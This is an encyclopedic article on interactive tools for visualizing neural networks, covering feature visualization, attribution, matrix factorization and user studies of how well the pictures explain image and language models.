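# Interactive tools for visualizing neural networks, from Distill's interfaces to OpenAI's GPT-2 neuron viewer

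## What the tools display, and where they came from

Interactive tools for visualizing neural networks let a person inspect what a network does between its input and its output. Some are web pages, some are articles with live diagrams, and others are software libraries that draw pictures in a programmer's notebook. Researchers built the best-known ones between 2015 and 2023, at first for networks that classify images and later for language models. These tools are needed because a neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until the outputs come out right. AlexNet, a widely copied image classifier from 2012, has 60 million parameters. A person would learn almost nothing from reading them one by one, so most of the tools instead display the values that the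 network computes on a particular picture or sentence.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new list, and each number in the new list comes from one neuron, or unit. In a typical image network, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A neuron's value on a given input is called its activation. Later layers build on earlier ones. According to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the first layer of an image classifier may respond to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to things as complex as a building.

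*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) follows a photograph of a Labrador retriever through GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier that later papers call InceptionV1. The article appeared in Distill, an online journal for machine-learning articles with interactive diagrams. It shows the activations of one layer as a cube. The cube's width and height correspond to positions in the photograph, and its depth corresponds to the layer's detectors, all of which the network applies at every position. A channel is one detector run at all positions. If a channel detects floppy ears, its slice of the cube has high values where the dog's ears are and low values elsewhere. Writers on image networks often call a whole channel a neuron, since the same computation repeats across the picture. At each position, the layer's values form an activation vector.

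Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, holds one vector for every token and revises these vectors in a stack of blocks. The attention part of each block passes information between tokens, and each attention head computes how much each token draws on the others. In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the plural of "keys" across to "cabinet", where the model has to predict the next word. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Its neurons resemble those of an image network, but they act at positions in a sentence instead of positions in a picture.

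A feed-forward neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the token's running vector, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neuron is commonly thought to detect a pattern in the text and promote certain words as the continuation, a reading that *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces to work from 2021. In the example, some neurons would favour "are" over "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

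### What a person can ask of an activation

A person can't interpret a raw activation on its own. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), announcing the Distill article on Google's research blog, gave the example "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which they said does not help even experts. The number is only an index. Training assigns no names to neurons, and in most layers their order is arbitrary, so neuron 537 is no closer in meaning to 538 than any other neuron is. A tool therefore has to pair the activation with something a person can recognize, such as a picture, a set of text passages or a short description.

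A tool can show what a unit responds to in general, what is active on a particular input, or what caused a particular output. To show what a unit responds to, it can display top-activating examples, which are the real images or passages that activate the unit most, or a feature visualization, which is an image optimized to activate the unit strongly. Showing what caused an output requires attribution, an estimate of how much each pixel, token or neuron contributed to the result.

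A feature that a network detects in an image may contribute little to the classification. On a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the floppy-ear channel may be among the most active in its layer yet add almost nothing to the score for "tennis ball". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore separates activations from attribution, using one computation to summarize what the network detected and another to summarize what produced the classification. Activations are also safer to display, since they are the numbers that the network computed. Attribution requires choosing a method, and the article acknowledges that recent work had found many of the available methods unreliable.

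### The precursors, 2015 to 2018

Most of the ideas behind these tools existed by the summer of 2015. One of them came from recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers have since displaced them in language modelling. The most popular variant, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, keeps its memory in cells, each holding one number. At every step the new value of a cell is *f* × (old value) + *i* × *g*, where *g* is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The "gates" *f* and *i*, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value stays and how much of the candidate is added. When *f* is close to 1 and *i* is close to 0, the cell's value barely changes.

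In principle, a cell could record that the text is inside a quotation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) investigated whether training on real data ever produces such a cell. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. Then they printed passages with each character coloured by the value of a single cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell visibly tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and decaying until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code was more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training backpropagated errors through only 100. Because these static pictures show only selected cells, they establish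 that such cells exist but not how common they are.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which ran a close relative of AlexNet on a webcam feed and drew the activations of any layer live. For the fifth layer, it drew 256 small greyscale images, one per channel, each showing 13 by 13 values, for a total of 43,264 activations per frame. Clicking on a channel enlarged it and showed synthetic images that activate it, next to the nine image patches from the training set that activated it most. Users could therefore compare what a channel responds to in general with what it was doing at that moment, and many later interfaces use the same arrangement.

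Users could test a guess immediately by moving around in front of the camera. Channel 151 of that layer responded to human faces across changes of scale, pose and lighting, and also to the faces of cats and lions, although "face" was not one of the 1,000 categories that the network had learned to tell apart. When the camera showed nothing from those categories, the probabilities predicted by the output layer jumped about in response to webcam noise. Yosinski and colleagues had expected low, constant probabilities, and would not have seen these changes with a still image.

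DeepDream, from the same summer, produced pictures by optimization. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step towards whatever a network classified as, say, a banana, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. The results could expose a fault in what a network had learned. One network's pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The team also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected, until birds appeared in clouds. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code as a notebook on 1 July in *DeepDream* (2015), and artists took it up. The method was imprecise for inspection, because amplifying a whole layer does not show which neuron produced which part of the picture. Still, Olah and Satyanarayan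 trace the Distill work on individual neurons directly back to it.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues returned to recurrent networks with *LSTMVis*, which added search. They released the tool in June 2016 and revised it in response to users' comments; the journal version is dated 2018. The user drags the mouse across a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool finds the hidden states (single numbers in the network's memory, the counterpart of neurons) that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can choose to exclude states that are also above it on the word before or the word after. The tool then searches a large body of text, finds the corresponding set of states for each candidate stretch, and ranks the candidates by how many states they share with the selected phrase. It lists the 50 best matches, which the user can colour by part of speech or any other annotation.

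For a network trained to predict the next word in newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, with different opening words and lengths. Selecting the beginnings of verb phrases mostly returned verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues sensibly treated this as a hypothesis and tested it statistically outside the tool. They computed the same on-off patterns for all the annotated phrases in a standard collection and found that the patterns did separate noun phrases from verb phrases.

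LSTMVis also qualified the earlier result on single cells. Strobelt and colleagues found that individual states were rarely meaningful in text and biological sequences, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. In pop songs written out as chords, a single state could follow a whole progression. Karpathy's networks read characters and the newspaper model read words, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that the coloured passages showed exceptional cells.

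They also observed that the website drew about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only around 10% of users tried the online demo. Most of these stayed with the datasets from the explanatory video, so an interactive tool does not by itself lead people to explore.

### Polysemantic neurons

The Deep Visualization Toolbox had already shown that labelling a channel from its top-activating images can produce a wrong, or at least incomplete, label, a problem that recurs throughout the history of these tools. Channel 2 of the fifth layer responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its nine top-activating images showed no flowers. On webcam input, however, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket.

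A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, not a subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for tools that put one picture or phrase next to each neuron. They are a worse problem for anyone tracing connections, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

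Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons. Much of the field therefore moved from studying neurons to studying directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks.

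This conclusion is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence, and that weak tools and faults in InceptionV1's architecture explain much of the apparent muddle in its late layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what language-model neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has a single effect on the output, which is to promote the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

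The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible, and most of the older tools displayed only the inputs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models and found that within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This affects how much a person would have to read but does not show whether each neuron has one meaning.

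### The seven main tools

The tools below appeared between 2018 and 2023, and the order is that of their first release or publication.

| Tool | Year | Builder | Type of model | Unit on display | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building-blocks interfaces | 2018 | Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, mostly at Google | Image classifier | Neurons, positions, channels and groups of them | Interactive article |
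| Activation atlases | 2019 | Researchers at Google and OpenAI | Image classifier | Averaged activation vectors | Interactive article |
| BertViz | 2019 | Jesse Vig | Transformer language models | Attention heads | Library for notebooks |
| OpenAI Microscope | 2020 | OpenAI | Image networks | Channels and neurons | Website |
| Language Interpretability Tool | 2020 | Google | Mainly language models | Single examples, with predictions and saliency maps (heatmaps of attribution) | Library with a browser interface |
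| Ecco | 2020 (paper 2021) | Jay Alammar | Transformer language models | Tokens and groups of feed-forward neurons | Library for notebooks |
| GPT-2 neuron viewer | 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-2, a transformer language model | Single feed-forward neurons, with written descriptions | Website |

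## Labelling neurons with optimized images

The building-blocks interfaces label neurons with pictures instead of indices. They make these pictures with feature visualization, a method that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an image, the reverse of training. DeepDream did this for a whole layer at once, but labelling one neuron requires an image that is made for that neuron alone and that a person can understand.

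### From noise to a picture

Let *f*(*x*) be the activation of the chosen unit on an image *x*. The goal is arg max *f*(*x*), the image on which the activation is largest. No formula gives this image directly, so the program starts from random noise and repeats the step

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*,

as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes it. For each pixel, the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x* gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased, and η sets the size of the step. This procedure, gradient ascent, climbs to a nearby peak that need not be the highest one, so the picture can depend on the noise it started from.

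The user also chooses what *f* measures, such as a neuron at one position or a channel across all positions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used channels. For the output layer, they preferred a class's raw score to its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

"Feature Visualization" argues that optimizing an image, though less simple than searching through real photographs, separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If a channel responds to grass, the photographs that activate it most may all show football matches, and a person could easily label it "football". An optimized image should include players only if they also raise the activation.

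### Keeping the picture readable

Without further constraints, the procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert linked this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them. They did not fully understand its cause, but it comes partly from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which create checkerboard patterns in the derivatives.

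The remedy is regularization, which means adding any constraint that favours natural-looking images. Blurring the image at each step removes the noise but also genuine edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at random before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after these small changes. Restricting the search to images that a separately trained generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear what came from the network under inspection and what came from the generator.

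The 2017 pictures relied on random transformations and a change of coordinates. The program adjusted the strengths of coarse and fine patterns across the whole image rather than individual pixels. It scaled these patterns so that the fine ones did not dominate, and it used colour coordinates that removed the usual correlations between colours. Each picture took 2,560 steps, during which the program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%.

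Google released Lucid, a software library for making these images, alongside the building-blocks article in 2018. A Lucid tutorial shows that the image used to label a neuron is a compromise between strong activation and readability. Random transformations make the image easier to read but lower the activation. After 512 steps, one channel of InceptionV1 reached an activation of about 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of transformations. The change of coordinates, by contrast, raised another channel's activation from 809 to 1,191 in the same number of steps.

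A single picture may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. To counter this, *Feature Visualization* optimized several images together and added a term that rewards them for differing. For each image *a*, the program builds a table *G*ₐ that records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions, a summary that other researchers had used to capture artistic style. The term is

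*C* = −Σ (*G*ₐ · *G*_b) / (‖*G*ₐ‖ ‖*G*_b‖),

summed over all pairs of different images, so it grows as the tables become less alike. For one channel, the ordinary picture showed eyes and downward curves and suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The photographs broadly agreed, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The pressure to differ can itself add irrelevant details, including eyes, so a person still has to check the pictures against real images.

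### The semantic dictionary

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used pictures of every channel to replace a list of numbers with a semantic dictionary. The dictionary pairs each activation with the picture of its neuron and sorts the pairs by strength. Any direction in activation space can have a picture and an entry, not just individual neurons.

The dictionary's interface needs little computation, as its Lucid notebook shows. The notebook passes a photograph of a puppy and a kitten through the network and keeps the activations of one layer. At each position, it finds the four channels with the strongest activations, fetches their pictures from a sheet prepared in advance, and draws a bar under each picture to show the strength. The user changes the position by moving the mouse over the photograph. Making the sheets took a few hours on a graphics processor, but the pictures can be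 reused for any photograph.

For the dog, the dictionary's entries are pictures that most people would call a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur, listed strongest first. The floppy ear raises the network's probability for "Labrador retriever" and "beagle", but showing this requires attribution as well as the dictionary.

The dictionary shows the same picture for a channel regardless of what activated it. For the neuron described earlier, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts, it could show a cat's face next to a photograph of a car. The article acknowledged that its interfaces depend on neurons keeping a fairly consistent meaning across images, and suggested showing varied pictures for those that do not. It also used GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons still under investigation. Dictionaries for other networks may therefore be less clear.

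### Pictures instead of words

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* preferred to label a neuron with a typical example in the network's own medium, such as an image for a vision network or a sound clip for an audio network, because words lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Some patterns are familiar to the eye but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn abstractions that are alien to people, for which no words exist.

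Much of the same team later tested the argument in practice, though unintentionally. For *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the network's first 1,056 neurons into named families, such as curve detectors and fur detectors. When they lacked a word, they adapted one, such as "evolute", a geometry term they used for units that detect curves facing away from the centre. The names helped them communicate and divide up the work. So people can extend their vocabulary to cover what a network has learned, at least in the early layers.

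The same exercise also produced cases that support the original argument. Some units in the fifth layer seemed partway to detecting animal parts but still responded to much else, and the team found them hard to describe. Net Dissect, an earlier method that automatically labels each unit with the concept it correlates with best, had matched one unit to "cat", although the unit appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

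A short label from a fixed list fits the whisker unit poorly, and a single shared label fits the floppy-ear detectors poorly, but longer descriptions, such as "whiskers pointing left", could handle both cases. OpenAI's later viewer would use written descriptions of this kind. Images lose information too. One channel's image looked like a dog's head, but the channel responded to fur. The case for images is strongest for patterns that nobody can name, but there it relies on the testable assumption that a person who sees the image will understand what the neuron does.

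### Whether the pictures help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen ran the first such test on the middle layers of a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used pictures made with the 2017 method for InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is the usual type of image network. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activate a channel and nine that minimally activate it, then had to choose which of two ordinary photographs strongly activated the same channel. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

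The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures as reference images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which were included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimized pictures and 91% with photographs in the same arrangement. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were slightly better for channels hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

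The second experiment included a condition much closer to the semantic dictionary, in which participants saw one strongly activating image per channel. They answered correctly about 65% of the time with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. A single optimized image, which the dictionary uses as a label, therefore gives some information about a channel, but much less than a set of examples.

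One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the participants were also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images. The choice of test images matters more for how far the percentages generalize. The test images came from the extreme ends of each channel's activation range, to give participants the best chance of success, and images with moderate activations would probably be harder to tell apart.

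Some of the difficult channels had reference images that did not match any human concept, or that varied too much for a common element to stand out. The argument against words implies that pictures should have had the advantage on these channels, but people struggled with them. Neither this experiment nor its successor included written labels, so they don't show whether labels or pictures would have worked better.

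*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested a claim that the first study had not, that optimized images isolate what causes a unit to activate. Photographs may not do this. Those of dogs' eyes, for instance, usually include the rest of the face, so they may not reveal which of the two activates the unit. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responds to eyes would choose the copy in which the dog's eyes remained visible.

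The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Participants chose correctly 67% of the time with optimized pictures and 66% to 67% of the time with the alternatives, which included plain photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Without reference images, they chose correctly 60% of the time. Simple rules that ignore the channel, such as choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible, were correct 63% of the time. The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the result.

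On this evidence, optimized images help a little, but they show no advantage in identifying causes, which was the main reason for making them. The squares had a fixed size and could not cover exactly the part that mattered. This limited how high anyone could score, but it affected every type of reference image equally.

Both studies tested the 2017 method, and newer methods may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the same covered-square task with 174 participants and three networks to evaluate a more recent method, MACO. The type of visualization and the network both significantly predicted whether people chose correctly, so results for one method on InceptionV1 may not apply to other methods or networks. Another new method, *VITAL* (2025), did better than earlier ones in almost all parts of a study with 58 people. Part of that study asked about pictures in relation to a target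 word, so it at least partly measured how well pictures convey things that already have names, which are easy to describe in words.

### Whether the pictures reflect the network

A picture could help people in an experiment and still misrepresent how the network processes photographs, a possibility Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data.

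Researchers have shown that a network can be deliberately altered to make its optimized images misleading. They added components to InceptionV1 that had almost no effect on photographs but controlled the result when an image was being optimized. This let them make the pictures for the last layer show whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered all the pictures in that layer, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a different technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. They concluded that an auditor should not rely on such pictures for a network that someone else trained.

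Few networks contain a deliberate trick, so the more important test used an ordinary network. If an optimized picture for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. In the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the optimized pictures scored near 0, which means that the cat picture's activations were about as similar to a cat photograph's as a pizza photograph's were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

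They ran this check on pictures for the last layer because each unit's class is known there. The dictionary in the Lucid notebook uses a middle layer, whose pictures could do better or worse on the same check. The result still matters for the original argument for optimization, because an image can activate a unit very strongly in a way that photographs do not.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose that a user knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Many different functions share the same two extremes. For any rule that the user applies to predict the unit's response to other images, there is a possible unit for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least

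(*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2,

which is no better than always guessing the midpoint. The result covers neural networks in general, and even functions as well-behaved as convex ones do not escape a version of it. Among the types of function they considered, only constants and straight-line functions of a single number allowed reliable prediction.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that trained neurons usually behave this way, and participants in the Tübingen experiments did predict better than chance. Top-activating photographs leave the same gap because they also come from one end of a neuron's range. The practical advice, more moderate than the paper's title, was to use the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and to combine them with real images. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2026) has since shown that one manipulation can alter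 both types of picture at once, so combining them does not protect against a dishonest developer, although it remains sensible for an ordinary network.

### Pictures as variable names

Critics sometimes tested a stronger claim than the researchers who developed the pictures had made. *Feature Visualization* had already said that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. In 2020, before the Tübingen results appeared, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compared a neuron's picture to a variable name in a computer program. A good name reminds the programmer what a value is for, but it need not describe everything the program does with it.

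Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Visualizing Weights*, a few months after the first experiment but not in reply to it. They were tracing connections between neurons and needed a compact symbol for each one. Feature visualization suited them because it runs automatically and produces a single image that is often very informative. This defence is reasonable for researchers who go on to study the neuron by other means, but weaker for a public interface, where most users will see only the picture and a misleading variable name can be worse than a number. It also gives no reason to prefer an optimized picture to a photograph, and people did better with a single photograph in Borowski's second experiment.

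*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the team's most thorough study of one family of neurons, uses optimized images as part of its evidence that curves cause these neurons to activate. The researchers also drew artificial curves and measured the activations to show that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and they considered these tests the most compelling evidence on that point. They classified real images at different levels of activation to rule out a second, unrelated meaning.

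## Tracing a classification through hidden layers

A channel's picture may show what the channel detects, but not whether that detection affected the classification. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they said their earlier work on neurons had left out the connection between detection and classification. The article makes this connection by applying attribution to hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output.

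### Three ways to slice a layer

The first step is to choose which parts of the layer to attribute the classification to. The article divides the layer's cube of activations in three ways. A column through the depth contains everything the layer detected at one position, a sheet across the width and height contains one channel's activations at every position, and a single cell is one neuron.

Columns mix all the detectors together, and sheets don't show where a detector was active. Single neurons keep both kinds of information, but there are far too many of them. The layer the article uses most, mixed4d, has 528 channels at each of 14 by 14 positions, or 103,488 neurons.

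The article shows what a layer detected at each position with a grid of pictures laid out like the photograph. Each picture is optimized towards the whole activation vector at its position, so it blends everything detected there. At one position in mixed4d, the four largest activations were 886, 599, 328 and 303, and the picture combines what those four channels and the rest respond to. Pictures are sized by the overall strength of the activations, so they are smaller where the layer detected little. As the user moves from early layers to later ones, the pictures change from edges to ears and snouts, but the grid still shows only what the network detected.

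### Activation times gradient

To estimate what caused the classification, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a linear approximation. Let *s* be the network's score for a class and *a* the activation of a neuron. The neuron's attribution is

*a* × ∂*s*/∂*a*,

where the derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 for "Labrador retriever". Its attribution is 3 × 0.5 = +1.5. A second neuron has an activation of 1 and a gradient of −2, so its attribution is −2. Although the first neuron is three times as active, the second has the larger effect, and it lowers the class score. The product estimates how much the score would drop if the neuron's activation fell to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

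These attributions can be summed over all channels at one position to give the position's attribution, or over all positions in one channel to give the channel's. Summing can hide opposing attributions because they partly cancel. If the two neurons above are at the same position, that position's attribution is only −0.5.

Attribution is usually shown with a saliency map, which applies it to the pixels of the input image. According to the article, a pixel means little on its own and changes with the photograph's brightness, and an ordinary saliency map covers only one class at a time. Applying attribution to hidden layers lets a user ask whether a floppy ear detected at some position mattered, instead of whether a pixel's colour did.

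The maps over positions are noisy when computed with the exact gradient. GoogLeNet's pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each small window, so that value gets all the credit. The team instead spread the credit across the window in proportion to the activations and cancelled the remaining checkerboard patterns. Part of the maps' smoothness therefore comes from this correction rather than from the network.

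### Following contributions between layers

The interface for positions computes the attribution of every position in each displayed layer to all 1,000 classes. It compresses each position's 1,000 values into a colour that roughly indicates which classes the position supports. When the user hovers over a position, a legend lists the classes to which it contributes most, and masks over the other layers show the positions connected to it.

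Koop's lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduced one of the findings. In the later layers, the dog's ear and snout and the cat's head mostly supported the expected classes. In mixed4d, however, the lower part of the snout supported "tennis ball" and "Granny Smith apple". Training photographs of dogs carrying balls might explain this, but the attribution alone cannot confirm it.

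A second interface does the same for channels. It shows pictures of the three channels that most support a class in each of five layers, from mixed3b (480 channels) to mixed4d. Hovering over a channel draws a heatmap of its activations on the photograph and lists the classes it supports. Clicking on it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supports most. The calculation is the same as before, but uses a later channel's activation instead of the class score. A user could start from "Labrador retriever", click on a floppy-ear channel, and then trace it down to the textures and curves that feed it. The attribution graphs of 2025 trace computations in language models in a similar way.

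In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) found some support for short lists like this one of three channels out of 528. They ranked the 5,484 channels of a GoogLeNet classifier with their own attribution method and switched off the highest-ranked ones, one after another, on 100 images. The prediction changed after an average of 3.7 channels had been switched off, so a short list can include channels that decide the outcome. But a prediction changes as soon as another class scores higher, so the experiment does not show that the other channels are unimportant. The Distill team expected that checking the many channels with slight effects would take a person hours.

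### Grouping neurons with matrix factorization

To reduce the amount a user has to read, the article lets a program find groups. Many channels are active together at the same positions, so a person loses little by treating them as one unit. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) finds such groups. The program flattens the cube into a table *A*, with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, which contain no negative numbers and satisfy

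*A* ≈ *WH*.

Each row of *H* describes a group as a mixture of channels. Each column of *W* gives the amount of one group at every position. The program adjusts both tables to minimize the squared error.

A made-up layer with four positions and three channels shows how this works. The first three columns of numbers are the activations, and the last two are the amounts of each factor that NMF could find.

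| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointy ear | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog's neck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's ear | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Where the animals touch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Group 1 is the mixture (2, 1, 0), two parts floppy ear to one part fur. Group 2 is (0, 1, 3), one part fur to three parts pointy ear. Where the animals touch, adding one unit of each group gives (2, 2, 3), which matches the activations exactly. The fur channel belongs to both groups, which would be impossible if the program assigned each channel to only one group.

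Groups can have attributions too, which in the following example gives the user two numbers to read instead of twelve. Suppose that the gradients for "Labrador retriever" are 0.5 for floppy ear, 0.1 for fur and −0.4 for pointy ear at every position. Group 1 accounts for a total of 8 units of floppy ear and 4 of fur, so its attribution is 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4. Group 2 accounts for 2 units of fur and 6 of pointy ear, so its attribution is 2 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.4 = −2.2.

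On a real layer the reduction is much greater. Six groups describe the 103,488 activations of mixed4d with 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers. The user sees only six pictures, each optimized for its group's mixture of channels and shown with a heatmap. In the figure that Koop reproduced, two of the groups raised the scores for dogs but favoured different breeds: one added 2.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and 3.3 to the score for "beagle", while the other added 3.8 and 0.6.

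Allowing only non-negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never below zero. It also means that groups can add to one another but not cancel out. They therefore summarize the activations less efficiently than unrestricted groups would, but in the team's experience they were more independent and easier to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports no measurement of this.

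Any small set of groups leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on which table is factorized. The article's figures factorize the activations, which preserves what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients would preserve what could change the result, and factorizing the attributions would preserve what produced it. A group found from activations may therefore be prominent in the photograph but hardly affect the classification, and a faint detail that decides the classification may not get a group.

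Groups found separately in two layers may not correspond to each other. To make a diagram linking eight groups in mixed4a to six in mixed4d, the team split each activation in the earlier layer according to which later groups it contributed to, then factorized the enlarged table. They were not confident that this was the best method and thought another might replace it.

The main drawback of NMF is that the program has to compute new groups for each image. The groups describe which channels were active together in one photograph, and according to the article, reusing them on another would not be effective. A user who has worked out what group 3 means must start again with the next photograph, whereas a channel keeps its picture and its number. The groups make one classification easier to read, but they cannot serve as a common set of terms for describing the network across images. The article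 pointed to other researchers' work on directions that keep their meaning across images as a better basis for comparing many examples.

### A grammar of interfaces

The article describes all these displays with one grammar, as combinations of the same parts. An interface consists of elements, each of which presents content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as optimized pictures or an ordinary heatmap. The content belongs to one or more layers, each split into positions, channels, neurons or groups, which the article calls atoms. Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer. In these terms, a semantic dictionary shows the activations of one hidden layer, split into neurons, as optimized pictures.

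The article's opening figure, which compares two possible classes for the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, needs only a few choices. The designer takes mixed4d, splits it into channels and presents them as optimized pictures. A filter then keeps the channels whose attributions differ most between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Finally, hovering over a channel brings up a heatmap. The figure gives these values for the six channels that remain:

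| Channel favours | Attribution to "Labrador retriever" | Attribution to "tiger cat" | Net evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 1.22 | −0.40 | 1.63 |
| Labrador retriever | 1.24 | −0.27 | 1.51 |
| Labrador retriever | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Tiger cat | −0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Tiger cat | −1.24 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Tiger cat | −0.43 | 1.29 | 1.72 |

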